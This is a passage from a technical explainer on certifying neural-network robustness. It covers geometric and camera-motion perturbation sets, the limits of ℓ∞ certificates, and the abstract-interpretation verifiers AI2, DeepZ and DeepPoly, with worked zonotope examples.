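Finding the lines for a rotation takes more work. DeepG, the method that Cohen and colleagues build on, samples some angles and fits a line below the sampled intensities. The intensity curve may dip below the line between samples, so DeepG also computes a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how fast the gap between curve and line can change with the angle. In an interval of width w, the gap is at least its value at the midpoint minus Lw/2. If the gap at the midpoint is 0.02 and L is 0.1 per degree, then over a one-degree interval the gap could be as low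 as 0.02 − 0.05 = −0.03, and lowering the line by 0.03 keeps it below the curve throughout that interval. Checking shorter intervals gives a smaller correction.

Cohen and colleagues replaced DeepG's slow search steps with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. They tested their tool, Super-DeepG, on the first 100 test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with rotations of up to 30 degrees either way. It certified all 98 digits that the network labelled correctly, using one-degree pieces and taking 0.40 seconds per image. DeepG certified the same number in 210.72 seconds per image, but it ran on an ordinary processor. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the network labelled 74 of 100 images correctly, and Super-DeepG certified 65 for rotations of up to 10 degrees.

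The width of the pieces still matters, since Super-DeepG certified only 86 digits with six-degree pieces. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) uses a tighter shape that bounds each pixel by several lines on each side instead of one. Cohen and colleagues quote its result for six-degree pieces as 91 digits, at 28.3 seconds per image compared with 1.14 for their own tool. On this test, cutting the range into smaller pieces raised the number of certified digits more than the tighter shape did, and took less time. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) extends linear pixel bounds to homographies, the distortions that appear when a camera views a flat surface from a new position.

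Each of these certificates covers what a particular program does to an image, and programs differ in how they interpolate between pixels. When a program looks up a point a quarter of a pixel across and a quarter of a pixel down from the nearest pixel, bilinear interpolation gives that pixel a weight of about 0.56, while the rule that Singh and colleagues used gives it about 0.61. A certificate for one rule does not automatically cover the other, and neither rule describes exactly how turning a real camera changes the picture.

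### Camera motion, generated images and sentences

Ladner and colleagues describe three benchmarks in the 2026 verification competition that use richer changes. MetaRoom concerns a robot that recognises objects indoors. Its designers start from a dense three-dimensional map of a room and compute what a camera would see as it moves along one axis or turns about another. They record the lowest and highest value each pixel takes in each colour during the movement. These ranges form a box with 5,376 dimensions (32 × 56 pixels in three colours).

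The movements are tiny: one example lets the camera move 10⁻⁵ metres (a hundredth of a millimetre) in either direction, so covering one centimetre would take 500 boxes. Another allows a turn of 0.00025 degrees. The specification realistically describes how pixels change together as the camera moves, but the box then discards the connection between them, as it does for rotation.

The distribution-shift benchmark joins a trained generative model to a digit classifier and treats the two as one network. The generative model takes a handwritten digit and a short list of numbers, called a latent code, and returns a slanted version of the digit. The input set consists of the fixed digit and a ball of latent codes around an average slant, which another network supplies. The verifier must therefore carry the codes through the generator as well as the classifier.

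A generator can describe a curved family of images without enclosing it in advance, though the analysis can lose precision inside the generator instead. The certificate covers only the images that the generator produces, so the proof doesn't show whether the generator draws a slanted 7 badly or never produces some slant that occurs in real handwriting.

Text raises a different difficulty because a sentence can't be changed by a small numerical amount such as 0.01. In the safeNLP benchmark, a language model called Sentence-BERT turns each sentence into a vector of numbers, its embedding, and a small network classifies the embedding. One task is to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other concerns medical questions to a chatbot. The designers altered letters and words in each sentence and had another language model, Vicuna, rephrase it. They then took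 the smallest 30-dimensional box containing the embeddings of all these variants. Verifiers must prove, for 1,080 such boxes, that the network puts every point in the positive class.

Most points in such a box do not correspond to any sentence, because the box contains infinitely many points and there are only finitely many sentences of any given length. The box also contains points that combine the first coordinate of one paraphrase with the second coordinate of another, and it has 2³⁰ corners, over a billion. A proof can therefore fail because of a point that no user could produce.

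The box can also miss real paraphrases. A new paraphrase falls outside if even one of its 30 coordinates lies beyond the sampled range. Suppose the coordinates vary independently and the new paraphrase comes from the same source as the samples. After 20 samples, each coordinate of the new paraphrase lies inside its sampled range with probability 19/21, so all 30 do with probability (19/21)³⁰, or about 5%. After 100 samples, this rises to about 55%. Real embeddings have related coordinates, so the true figures will differ, but a box built from a modest sample can easily leave out many paraphrases.

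*NLP Verification* (2024) uses the term "embedding gap" for this mismatch between regions of the embedding space and the meanings of sentences. It proposes measuring how well a verified region generalises by generating more variants of the sentences and checking whether they fall inside it. A larger box can contain more of these variants, but it is harder to verify and may include sentences with a different meaning. Even with a perfect box, the proof would not cover Sentence-BERT, because the verifier analyses only the small classifier.

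### One known input at a time

A certificate for a test image applies to a new image only if the new image lies in the same certified set. Suppose a network has a certificate at ε = 0.1 for each of 10,000 digit images. Each certificate covers a box that fills at most 0.2⁷⁸⁴ of the space of possible images, and all the boxes together fill less than one part in 10⁵⁴³. Although most of the remaining space is noise that nobody would submit, new handwritten digits usually lie outside the boxes too, because two people's strokes rarely cover the same pixels.

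A user could instead run the verifier on every image as it arrives. If an attacker has changed the image by at most ε, a certificate at radius ε around the received image also covers the unaltered original, so the attack did not change the label. This argument works only if the distance is the same in both directions. It fails for brightening, because the brightening set of a brightened image does not contain the darker original.

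A certificate does not cover changes that look small to people but lie outside the certified set. Shifting a white digit by one pixel can turn black pixels fully white along the edge of a stroke. The shifted image then lies outside every ℓ∞ ball around the original with a radius below 1.

A certificate treats all points in the set alike, however rarely they occur. In *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation*, Zhang and Wiklicky (2026) instead start from a probability distribution over the inputs and follow it through the layers, using a pseudo-inverse from linear algebra in place of a Galois connection. The result describes the average case but gives no guarantee about the worst case, so it can't replace a certificate.

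### When the right label changes inside the set

A network should give every input in a perturbation set the same label only if the correct label is the same for all of them. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that the correct label can change within the set. They studied invariance adversarial examples, which are the opposite of ordinary ones because a change of size at most ε alters the label people choose but not the network's. If the perturbation set of a correctly labelled image contains an input that people would label differently, a valid certificate proves that the network labels this input wrongly.

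They looked for such inputs on MNIST. For each of 100 digits, a program tried small rotations and shifts of digits from other classes, chose the closest match, and used it to guide a change within the permitted radius. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the radius. Forty people then labelled both altered and untouched digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them chose the same new label.

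At ε = 0.3, 21% of the automatic alterations and 26% of the manual ones succeeded. At ε = 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%. All of the people agreed on 98 of 100 unaltered digits, so they were not simply careless.

At the larger radius, a black pixel can rise to 0.4 and a white one can fall to 0.6, which removes most of the contrast between stroke and background. At ε = 0.5, the set around every image contains the grey image with all intensities at 0.5, so no network could have valid certificates for two images with different labels.

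Tramèr and colleagues tested the ε = 0.4 images on a network proven to be at least 87% accurate on the MNIST test set at that radius. On the 100 automatically generated images, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, consistent with the proof, but agreed with the new human labels only 63% of the time. On the 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about the same as random guessing among ten digits. The proof was correct, but the 87% referred to agreement with the original labels, which were no longer right for many of these images.

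These percentages come from images that the researchers designed to change the label. They refute the assumption that every image within 0.4 of a digit still shows the same digit, but they don't measure how often the network would be wrong on an image drawn at random from the set.

An undefended network agreed with people on 51% of the successful automatic alterations at ε = 0.4, and every defended network in the same comparison did worse. Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks against attacks of increasing radius, and found that the networks agreed with people on the altered digits less often as the training radius grew. Even training with a radius below 0.1 made a network more vulnerable to these larger alterations than an undefended one. Certificates at the small radius would still be correct, since the altered images lie outside the sets they cover.

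Constructing a replacement for ℓ∞ or ℓ2 that fully matches the correct labels is as hard as solving the classification task itself. Tramèr and colleagues prove this for what they call an aligned distance, under which every image is closer to all images with the same correct label than to any image with a different one. Given an aligned distance, one could keep a single labelled example of each class and always classify new images correctly by giving each the label of the nearest example.

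A useful certificate needs less than this, because the correct label only has to stay the same within the particular set being certified. A small enough radius achieves that for a clear image, but it excludes larger changes that are also harmless. In one of their examples, a change of ℓ2 size 19 replaces a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible. Any ℓ2 radius large enough to include all such noise also includes the pineapple image.

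How serious this problem is depends on the radius. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 per pixel reliably fooled human labellers and changes of 32/255 could turn one class into another. The 2026 competition benchmarks described by Ladner and colleagues use radii of 1/255, 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. These radii are well below the sizes at which researchers had shown the problem, but this does not prove that the correct label stays the same within them.

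### Why verifiers still fix the set

A proof needs a mathematical statement of which inputs it covers. Nobody has one yet for everyday categories such as pedestrians, though Lemesle and colleagues suggest that simulators or image generators may eventually supply it. An ℓ∞ ball is a crude but explicit substitute. Because the set is explicit, Tramèr and colleagues could search it for images whose correct label differs from the original's. Their work raises a strong objection to treating a certificate at a large radius as evidence of correct perception. The theorem about the set still holds, but the objection is a reason to have people check the set before relying on the theorem.

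The difficulty is much smaller when the inputs are physical quantities. Katz and colleagues analysed the networks of the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, each of which takes five numbers describing the positions and motion of two aircraft. One standard property, quoted by Lemesle and colleagues, is that the score of the advice "clear of conflict" must be at most 1,500 if the other aircraft is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while one's own aircraft flies at at least 1,145. The input region is a box, and each side has a meaning that an engineer can check.

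This claim differs from label stability. The region covers every situation of a certain type rather than being centred on one known input. The required output comes from a safety requirement, so a proof can show that the network is right by that standard and not merely constant. The system follows the advice with the lowest score, so a cap on the score of "clear of conflict" limits how unattractive that advice can become but doesn't by itself make the network choose it. ACAS Xu also has a lookup table that specifies the permitted advice, and researchers have stated the requirement that the network's decision agree with it for every input.

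In another competition benchmark, cersyve, the input set is the entire bounded range of a control system's states, each described by two to six numbers. The verifier must prove that a network meant to certify safety works correctly for every state in that range.

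## How did AI2 carry a set of images through a network?

After a verifier encloses the perturbed images in a shape, it has to carry that shape through every layer of the network. Gehr and colleagues at ETH Zurich built a system that does this and published it in 2018 as AI2, short for Abstract Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence. In *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021), Urban and Miné call it the first use of abstract interpretation to verify neural networks. Albarghouthi credits Gehr and colleagues with first applying zonotopes to network verification, and traces zonotopes to a 2005 paper by Girard on hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete switches.

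### What verifiers could do before

Earlier verifiers translated the network and the property into constraints and gave them to a solver. According to Urban and Miné, the first such method came from Pulina and Tacchella, who tested it on a network with three hidden neurons and later reached 20.

Katz and colleagues raised the size to 300 ReLU neurons with their solver, Reluplex. They checked safety properties of the collision-avoidance networks, and also checked whether one network's label stayed the same around each of five input points. The slowest of these stability proofs, at a radius of 0.1, took about four hours. For the same point at a radius of 0.01, Reluplex needed six seconds. Each network takes only five input values, compared with 784 for a small image of a digit, and Reluplex could not yet handle convolutional or max-pooling layers.

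*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) had already analysed a convolutional network with a tool called Planet, so Gehr and colleagues slightly overstated the gap when they wrote that no existing sound analyser handled such networks. Ehlers's network had one convolutional layer, one pooling layer and 1,341 nodes in total. In under two minutes, Planet proved that changing each pixel of a certain handwritten 3 by up to 8% of the intensity range, with the border left alone, could not make the network classify it as a 4. At 12%, Planet timed out after four hours. Ehlers had shrunk a standard design called LeNet, because computing a lower bound for a single neuron in the full version took more than 30 minutes. AI2's advance was to analyse convolutional networks of a size people actually used.

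### Layers written as cases

AI2 needs very few rules because Gehr and colleagues first rewrite every layer as a conditional affine transformation. This is either an affine map, a choice between conditional affine transformations based on conditions, or one such transformation applied after another. The conditions can only compare one value with another or with zero.

A ReLU on neuron i becomes a choice between two cases:

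- if zᵢ ≥ 0, return the whole list of values z unchanged;
- if zᵢ < 0, set zᵢ to 0 and leave the other values alone.

Both branches are affine. A layer with n ReLU neurons is n of these steps in a row, one for each neuron.

Max pooling shrinks an image by dividing it into blocks and keeping the largest value in each. An affine map first reorders the image so that each block's values are adjacent. A block with values v₁, v₂, v₃ and v₄ then has four cases, one for each possible position of the largest value. The first case applies if v₁ is at least as large as the others, and returns v₁. For the block 0, 1, 2, −4, the third case applies and returns 2.

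AI2 then has one rule for each way of building a function:

1. For an affine map, apply the map to the shape.
2. For a composition, apply the rules of its parts one after another.
3. For a choice, cut the shape down to the part that satisfies each condition, apply each branch to its own part, and enclose all the results in one shape.

The cutting operation is called the meet, written ⊓, and the enclosing operation is the join, written ⊔. The meet must keep every point that satisfies the condition, but it may also keep points that violate it. The join must contain every point of the shapes it combines. If both operations and the affine map are sound, the earlier proof for composed layers covers the whole network. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) calls this method "split-and-join".

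An abstract domain has to supply a meet, a join, an affine map and an empty shape for cases that never occur. Gehr and colleagues could therefore use boxes, zonotopes and polyhedra from Apron, an existing program-analysis library, without writing new layer rules for each.

Polyhedra and zonotopes both have exact affine maps. Polyhedra also have an exact meet and lose precision only at the join, which takes the convex hull of the pieces, while zonotopes add points at both the meet and the join. *A Logical Product Approach to Zonotope Intersection* (Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot, 2010), which AI2 cites for its meet, notes that the intersection of two zonotopes need not be a zonotope and has no best zonotope enclosing it. The paper handles a condition by adding constraints on the noise symbols.

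### Four points through one layer

The points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2) served earlier to show a zonotope succeeding where a box fails. In the AI2 paper they go through a full layer with two ReLU neurons. The starting zonotope is

z₀ = (1 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂, 2 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₃),

where each noise symbol ranges over [−1, 1]. This is a hexagon with corners (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, 2), (2, 3), (1, 3) and (0, 2). The symbol ε₁ appears in both coordinates and so ties them together, which is why the hexagon leaves out the box corners (0, 3) and (2, 1).

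The layer's matrix has rows (2, −1) and (0, 1), so it computes y₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ and y₂ = x₂. Substituting the expressions for x₁ and x₂ gives

z₁ = (0.5ε₁ + ε₂ − 0.5ε₃, 2 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₃).

Half of the ε₁ term in y₁ cancels because x₁ and x₂ share that symbol. The lower bound is therefore −0.5 − 1 − 0.5 = −2, as in the first section, where the box gave a looser bound of −3.

The first ReLU acts on y₁, which runs from −2 to 2 in z₁. A neuron like this is called unstable because its input can have either sign within the shape. Gehr and colleagues restrict ε₂ to [0, 1] for the case y₁ ≥ 0 and to [−1, 0] for y₁ < 0.

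This meet keeps every point of the zonotope z₁ with y₁ ≥ 0. At height y₂ = 2 + t, z₁ spans the values of y₁ from −2 + |t| to 2 − |t|. Restricting ε₂ to [0, 1] raises the lower end to −1 + |t| and leaves the upper end unchanged. Since |t| is at most 1, the new lower end is never above 0. The meet also includes some surplus points with negative y₁. The other half works the same way, mirrored.

The first half passes through the ReLU unchanged. In the second half, the ReLU sets y₁ to 0, which flattens the shape to the segment from (0, 1) to (0, 3). That segment already lies inside the first half, so the join is just the first half:

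z₆ = (0.5ε₁ + ε₂ − 0.5ε₃, 2 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₃), with ε₂ in [0, 1].

The second ReLU acts on y₂, which lies between 1 and 3. Its negative case is empty, and the shape stays as it is. (The paper prints this condition with the first coordinate instead of the second. That must be a slip, since the first coordinate does go below zero in z₆.)

Finally, AI2 checks that the network outputs label 2, which here means y₂ ≥ y₁. It intersects the final shape with the opposite condition, y₂ < y₁, to see whether any points remain. The difference y₂ − y₁ = 2 − ε₂ + ε₃ has a minimum of 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, so no point in the shape has y₂ < y₁, and the proof succeeds.

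The proof succeeds only because Gehr and colleagues count ties in favour of label 2. The four points end up at (0, 1), (1, 1), (0, 3) and (2, 2), and the second and fourth are ties. If label 2 had to score strictly higher at every point, the claim would be false and no sound method could prove it.

Here are the lower bounds from both domains:

| quantity | true minimum on the four points | box | zonotope |
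|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ before the ReLUs | −1 | −3 | −2 |
| y₁ after the ReLUs | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| y₂ − y₁ after the ReLUs | 0 | −2 | 0 |

The box is more precise in the second row. A ReLU never returns a negative number, and the box excludes negative values, while the zonotope still contains the extra points from the meet. So a zonotope analysis isn't always more precise than a box analysis, though it is for the question that decides the label here.

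### When one zonotope is too few

In the example network, the affine step maps the inputs from −1 to 1 to the segment of points (ε, −ε). AI2 then splits this segment where the first neuron's value is zero. The positive half runs from (0, 0) to (1, −1). In the negative half, the ReLU sets the first value to zero, which gives the segment from (0, 0) to (0, 1). The join must enclose both segments in one zonotope, and there are several ways to do that.

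Suppose the join returns the parallelogram with corners (0, 0), (1, −1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The second neuron then splits it into two triangles. No single zonotope is the best enclosure of the triangle with b ≥ 0, but using the whole parallelogram to enclose it is sound. The other triangle flattens to the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 0), which the parallelogram already contains. The final shape is therefore the same parallelogram, which certified label L in the earlier comparison of enclosures.

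If AI2's rules handle the second neuron first, the same kind of choice produces the mirror-image parallelogram with a corner at (−1, 1), which failed in that comparison. A join that always returned the tightest box would fail in either order, because it would end with the unit square. The three rules leave these choices to the domain, so one correct implementation can certify a label that another does not.

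The analysis can also postpone the join. If it keeps both segments as separate zonotopes, the second neuron turns them into the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and the segment from (0, 0) to (0, 1). Together, these segments contain exactly the pairs that the network produces, and both margins are positive throughout, whichever neuron comes first.

*Optimization and Abstraction* (Anderson, Pailoor et al., 2019) gives a slightly larger example with two inputs, each between 0 and 1. The margin of the correct label is 4.2 − 2r₁ − 0.1r₂, where r₁ and r₂ are the outputs of two ReLU neurons. Its true minimum is 0.1, at r₁ = 2 and r₂ = 1. A box also allows r₁ = 2 and r₂ = 4, where the margin is −0.2. The single joined zonotope still allows r₁ = 2 and r₂ = 2, where the margin is 0. Two separate zonotopes exclude both pairs and prove that every input in the range gets the correct label.

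AI2 offers a bounded powerset domain, in which each element is a set of up to N zonotopes and represents all the points in any of them. The join combines two sets and can drop redundant zonotopes. AI2 certifies a label when the final check succeeds for every zonotope in the set.

Without the limit N, the number of pieces could double at every unstable neuron, so six such neurons could produce 64 pieces. When a set contains more than N zonotopes, AI2 puts the tightest box around each one, finds the two boxes whose centres are closest, and replaces the two corresponding zonotopes with their join. It repeats this until the set is within the limit. This takes little computation but ignores the property to be proved, so it can merge two pieces that must stay separate for the proof to succeed.

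### The 2018 experiments

Gehr and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using seven fully connected designs and one LeNet-style convolutional design for each dataset. The fully connected designs ranged from three layers of 20 neurons each to nine layers of 200 (written 9×200). The largest network was the CIFAR-10 convolutional one, with about 53,000 neurons, roughly three quarters of them in its first two layers. Later analyses handle much larger networks, including one with 967,000 neurons listed by Urban and Miné.

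The AI2 evaluation used 10 images from each collection and six brightening bounds δ: 0.001, 0.005, 0.025, 0.045, 0.065 and 0.085. This gives 60 properties per collection. Each property holds if the label stays the same throughout one image's brightening set. These sets are fairly narrow. Even at the largest bound, only 84 of the 784 pixels in the handwritten 8 from the first section may change.

On the convolutional networks, AI2 proved every property at the smallest bound and at least one at the largest. It finished within a minute and a half on MNIST and within an hour on CIFAR-10. With boxes, it proved nothing on the MNIST network at δ = 0.025 or above, while with zonotopes it proved the label for eight of the ten images at both 0.025 and 0.045. The difference was smaller on the CIFAR-10 network, where AI2 proved the same properties with both domains at the two largest bounds.

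The effect of the domain is clearest on the 9×200 MNIST network, where boxes proved 11 of the 60 properties and single zonotopes proved 43. On the CIFAR-10 network of the same design, boxes proved 25 and single zonotopes 35. Gehr and colleagues left out polyhedra because analysis with them took several days even on the smallest networks.

Sets of up to 64 zonotopes proved 45 properties on the 9×200 MNIST network, only two more than single zonotopes. (The paper also says that 64 zonotopes did better at each of the four largest bounds, which would require at least four more properties, so one of its figures must be wrong.) The network has 1,800 hidden neurons, and if many of these are unstable, 64 zonotopes are enough to split on only a few of them.

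In a comparison on the fully connected MNIST networks, AI2 and Reluplex each had one hour per property. On networks with up to 600 neurons, Reluplex usually finished within minutes, and the two systems proved roughly the same properties. AI2 proved slightly more because Reluplex sometimes crashed. On the 6×200 network, AI2 with 64 zonotopes proved 57 properties and Reluplex proved three. On the 9×200 network, Reluplex proved none. Without the time limit, Reluplex often needed more than 24 hours for properties that AI2 had already proved.

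These counts include only proofs, which favours AI2. Reluplex is complete, and on the 9×200 network it refuted some of the properties with counterexamples. AI2 can't do this, so when it fails to prove 15 of 60 properties, we can't tell how many of the 15 are false.

The comparison also covers only one early solver, Reluplex. Urban and Miné report that MIPVerify, a later complete tool, found nearest adversarial examples two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex. The 2018 result shows that enclosures could handle networks on which the best-known exact method of the time failed, but not how far exact methods in general lag behind.

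Anderson and colleagues provide a partly independent check. They had no access to the original AI2, so they rebuilt it from the paper's description. They ran it on 602 brightening properties of seven networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds of processor time per property. The version with 64 zonotopes timed out on every property of their convolutional network.

Their own verifier, Charon, solved 84.7% more problems than the single-zonotope version and 59.7% more than the 64-zonotope version. The 64-zonotope version therefore solved about 16% more problems than the single-zonotope version, which is a larger gain than the increase from 43 to 45 but still modest for the extra time. Part of Charon's lead comes from searching for counterexamples, which AI2 doesn't do.

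### Comparing defences

To compare defences on the line sets described earlier, Gehr and colleagues retrained the convolutional MNIST network with each of three defences and picked 20 images at random. For each image and network, they looked for the verified bound, the largest step δ up to which AI2, using single zonotopes, could prove that the label held along the line.

| network | change in training | average verified bound |
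|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 0.026 |
| GSS | extra penalty based on the one-step attack | 0.031 |
| Ensemble | similar penalty, with attacks computed on other networks | 0.042 |
| MMSTV | training on images altered by the multi-step attack PGD | 0.209 |

The GSS and MMSTV defences are named by the initials of the researchers who proposed them. The MMSTV network had the largest verified bound for all 20 images.

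The last column gives the largest step for which AI2 can prove the label, so it depends on how tight the enclosures are as well as on how robust the network is. Suppose two networks both keep their label up to a step of 0.3. If the first has many unstable neurons along the line, its enclosures may become so loose that AI2 can prove the label only up to 0.05. If the second has few, AI2 may prove it up to 0.2. The verified bounds would differ by a factor of four although the networks are equally robust.

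The brightening experiments show that changing the analyser alone can greatly affect how many properties are proved. On the same 9×200 network, AI2 proved 11 properties with boxes and 43 with zonotopes. A defence can therefore raise the verified bound by making the network more stable, by making it easier to analyse, or both. In a two-page summary of the work, Gehr and colleagues write that the defences produce networks that differ in how "amenable they are to verification using our AI2 system".

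An attack would help to separate the two effects. Because the set is a line, one can run the network at thousands of points along it and note where the label first changes, which gives an upper limit on the true bound. If that limit were close to 0.026 for the original network, the network itself would be fragile along the line. If it were close to 0.2, most of the difference from MMSTV would come from the analysis. Gehr and colleagues report only the verified bounds.

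The search halved the range of candidate steps six times, which leaves an error of up to 1/64 of the starting range for each image. If that range ran from 0 to 1, the error could be about 0.016, three times the difference between the Original and GSS averages. The search can also miss a larger bound because, with zonotopes, a proof may fail at one step but succeed at a larger one. Every bound it returns is still a valid certificate, but it may not be the largest AI2 could have found.

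The samples in both sets of experiments were small. If eight of ten images were proved at some bound, that would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 44% to 97%, even if the images were a random sample. The 60 properties are also less informative than 60 separate images would be, because they reuse the same ten images and each smaller brightening set lies inside the larger ones. The difference between boxes and zonotopes is better supported, because both were tested on the same properties and the gap was wide.

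In the comparison of defences, MMSTV won 20 times out of 20, so its lead is very unlikely to have come from the choice of images. But the experiment used only one trained network for each defence, so it can't show how much the verified bound would vary between training runs of the same defence.

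## How do later domains keep relations between neurons?

AI2 handled an unstable neuron by cutting the zonotope in two and joining the results. The join was slow, and the shape it returned depended on choices unrelated to the property being proved. Later in 2018, Singh, Gehr and colleagues replaced both steps with one formula in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*. Their verifier, DeepZ, writes a new expression for the neuron's output and leaves all the other expressions unchanged.

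### The parallelogram around a ReLU

Let x be the neuron's input and y = ReLU(x) its output, and suppose x lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u. The graph of y runs flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (u, u). DeepZ encloses it in a parallelogram with vertical sides at x = l and x = u. The top and bottom sides have some slope λ between 0 and 1.

The line y = λx never rises above the graph and touches it at the origin, so it can serve as the bottom. The top has to clear both ends of the graph. At x = u the graph is (1 − λ)u above the bottom line, and at x = l it is −λl above it, so the parallelogram's height is the larger of these two numbers. Increasing λ shrinks the first number and enlarges the second. The height is therefore smallest when they are equal:

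(1 − λ)u = −λl, which gives λ = u/(u − l).

The height is then −ul/(u − l). Let μ be half of that, so μ = −ul/(2(u − l)). The line midway between top and bottom is λx + μ, and DeepZ's rule is

y = λx + μ + μ·ε_new,

where ε_new is a new noise symbol ranging over [−1, 1].

The term λx carries over every noise symbol in the expression for x, so y stays related to the other neurons that share those symbols. The new symbol, ε_new, represents how far y lies above or below the middle line. This distance depends only on x, but the zonotope lets ε_new vary independently, so the rule loses precision. For example, if l = −1 and u = 3, then λ = 0.75 and μ = 0.375, and the zonotope allows y to be as low as −0.75, although a ReLU never returns a negative number.

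For a stable neuron the rule is exact, because y is either x or 0. The time to process an unstable neuron grows in proportion to the number of noise symbols. Each unstable neuron adds a symbol, and a larger radius usually makes more neurons unstable, so it also slows the analysis. Albarghouthi notes that a verifier can cap the number of symbols, which saves time but reduces precision.

The formula minimises the area of each parallelogram separately. Singh and colleagues also considered minimising the volume of the whole zonotope, but this would take too much computation and would no longer handle each neuron separately.

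DeepZ was tested on the first 100 test images of each dataset. The largest network, an MNIST classifier with 88,500 hidden units, was trained with DiffAI, which uses abstract interpretation to make networks easier to certify. At ε = 0.1, DeepZ proved 97% of the properties for this network, taking an average of 133 seconds each. On a smaller DiffAI network with 34,688 hidden units, it proved 97% at ε = 0.1, 79% at 0.2 and 37% at 0.3. On a CIFAR-10 DiffAI network with 62,464 units, it proved 50% at ε = 0.006.

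These networks suited the analyser, so the percentages don't predict how DeepZ would do on an ordinary network of the same size. A direct comparison on one fully connected network with 610 units is better evidence about the rule itself. In that comparison, AI2 was slower than DeepZ and proved considerably fewer properties. Fast-Lin, a verifier from outside abstract interpretation, proved as many properties as DeepZ because it encloses an unstable ReLU between the same two parallel lines, but it took up to 2.5 times as long.

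### DeepZ on the example network

In the example network, x = ε ranges over [−1, 1], and the two ReLU neurons receive ε and −ε. Both have l = −1 and u = 1, so λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.25. With new noise symbols η₁ and η₂, the outputs are

a = 0.25 + 0.5ε + 0.25η₁,

b = 0.25 − 0.5ε + 0.25η₂.

Substituting these into the margins gives

- over rival 1: 1.5 − a − b = 1 − 0.25η₁ − 0.25η₂, which is at least 0.5;
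- over rival 2: 1.25 + a − b = 1.25 + ε + 0.25η₁ − 0.25η₂, which is at least −0.25.

DeepZ proves the first margin positive but fails on the second. Boxes fail on the first, with a lower bound of −0.5, and prove the second, with a lower bound of 0.25. ε cancels in the first margin because both outputs depend on it, but a box does not record that dependence. DeepZ's lower bound of −0.25 on the second margin comes from the point a = −0.5, b = 1, which the box excludes because it keeps a at or above zero.

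A verifier can run both analyses and keep the better bound for each margin. The results here are 0.5 and 0.25, which certify label L.

Changing the slopes in the parallelograms doesn't achieve this in a single pass. Let λₐ and λ_b be the slopes for the two neurons. If neither exceeds 0.5, the bounds on the margins are

- over rival 1: twice the smaller slope, minus 0.5;
- over rival 2: 0.25 − λₐ.

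The first bound is positive only if both slopes exceed 0.25, and the second only if λₐ is below 0.25. Slopes above 0.5 don't help either. Two passes would succeed, one with slopes of 0.5 to prove the first margin positive and one with slopes of 0 to prove the second. With slopes of 0, the parallelogram is a rectangle and the analysis gives the same bounds as boxes.

### Two lines that need not be parallel

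Singh and colleagues' DeepPoly (2019) drops the requirement of parallel lines. For each neuron, it stores an affine lower bound and an affine upper bound in terms of earlier neurons, plus two numbers, l and u, that bound the neuron's value. The result is a restricted kind of polyhedron. A general polyhedron may need exponentially many inequalities, but DeepPoly keeps two affine ones per neuron.

An affine step needs no approximation, so both bounds equal the weighted sum itself. For an unstable ReLU, the upper bound is the line through (l, 0) and (u, u):

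y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

Both y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x are valid lower bounds. Keeping both would give the smallest convex shape around the graph, a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). DeepPoly keeps only one because the number of combinations would otherwise grow exponentially. If two neurons have two lower bounds each, their sum has four, and a sum of p such neurons has 2^p.

To choose between them, DeepPoly compares the areas of the triangles that each lower line forms with the upper line:

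- with y ≥ 0, the area is u(u − l)/2;
- with y ≥ x, the area is −l(u − l)/2.

DeepPoly uses the lower bound y ≥ 0 when u ≤ −l and y ≥ x otherwise. If l = −1 and u = 3, these bounds give triangles with areas 6 and 2, so DeepPoly picks y ≥ x. For the same l and u, DeepZ's parallelogram has area −ul = 3, and the exact triangle has area 1.5. DeepPoly's triangle is never larger than the parallelogram, and their areas are equal only when u = −l.

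Both of DeepPoly's triangles enclose the ReLU graph, but neither lies inside the other, and the domain can't store their intersection. So DeepPoly, like the zonotope domain, has no Galois connection with sets of points. Singh and colleagues therefore prove DeepPoly's layer rules sound using only the concretization function γ.

### Back-substitution

DeepPoly finds the number u for a neuron in a later layer by substituting affine bounds into the neuron's weighted sum, layer after layer, until only inputs remain. This gives tighter numbers than putting the previous layer's stored intervals into the sum. To compute a lower bound, DeepPoly replaces each neuron that has a positive coefficient with its affine lower bound, and each neuron that has a negative coefficient with its affine upper bound. For an upper bound, it does the opposite.

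Singh and colleagues illustrate this on a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. Two ReLU neurons output p = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and q = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and a neuron in the next layer computes p + q. Both ReLU inputs range over [−2, 2], so p and q are each at most 2, and intervals alone give p + q ≤ 4. The affine upper bounds are

p ≤ 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1 and q ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1.

Adding them cancels x₂ and gives p + q ≤ x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. The true maximum is 2.

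Keeping relations helps even more when comparing the labels' final scores. In the same network, one label's score is r + s + 1 and the other's is s, where r and s are outputs of the second ReLU layer. DeepPoly's intervals for the two scores are [1, 5.5] and [0, 2], which overlap, so they don't show which score is higher. But the margin is (r + s + 1) − s = r + 1, and r is never negative, so the margin is at least 1. DeepPoly therefore treats each margin as an extra neuron and bounds it by substituting into it directly.

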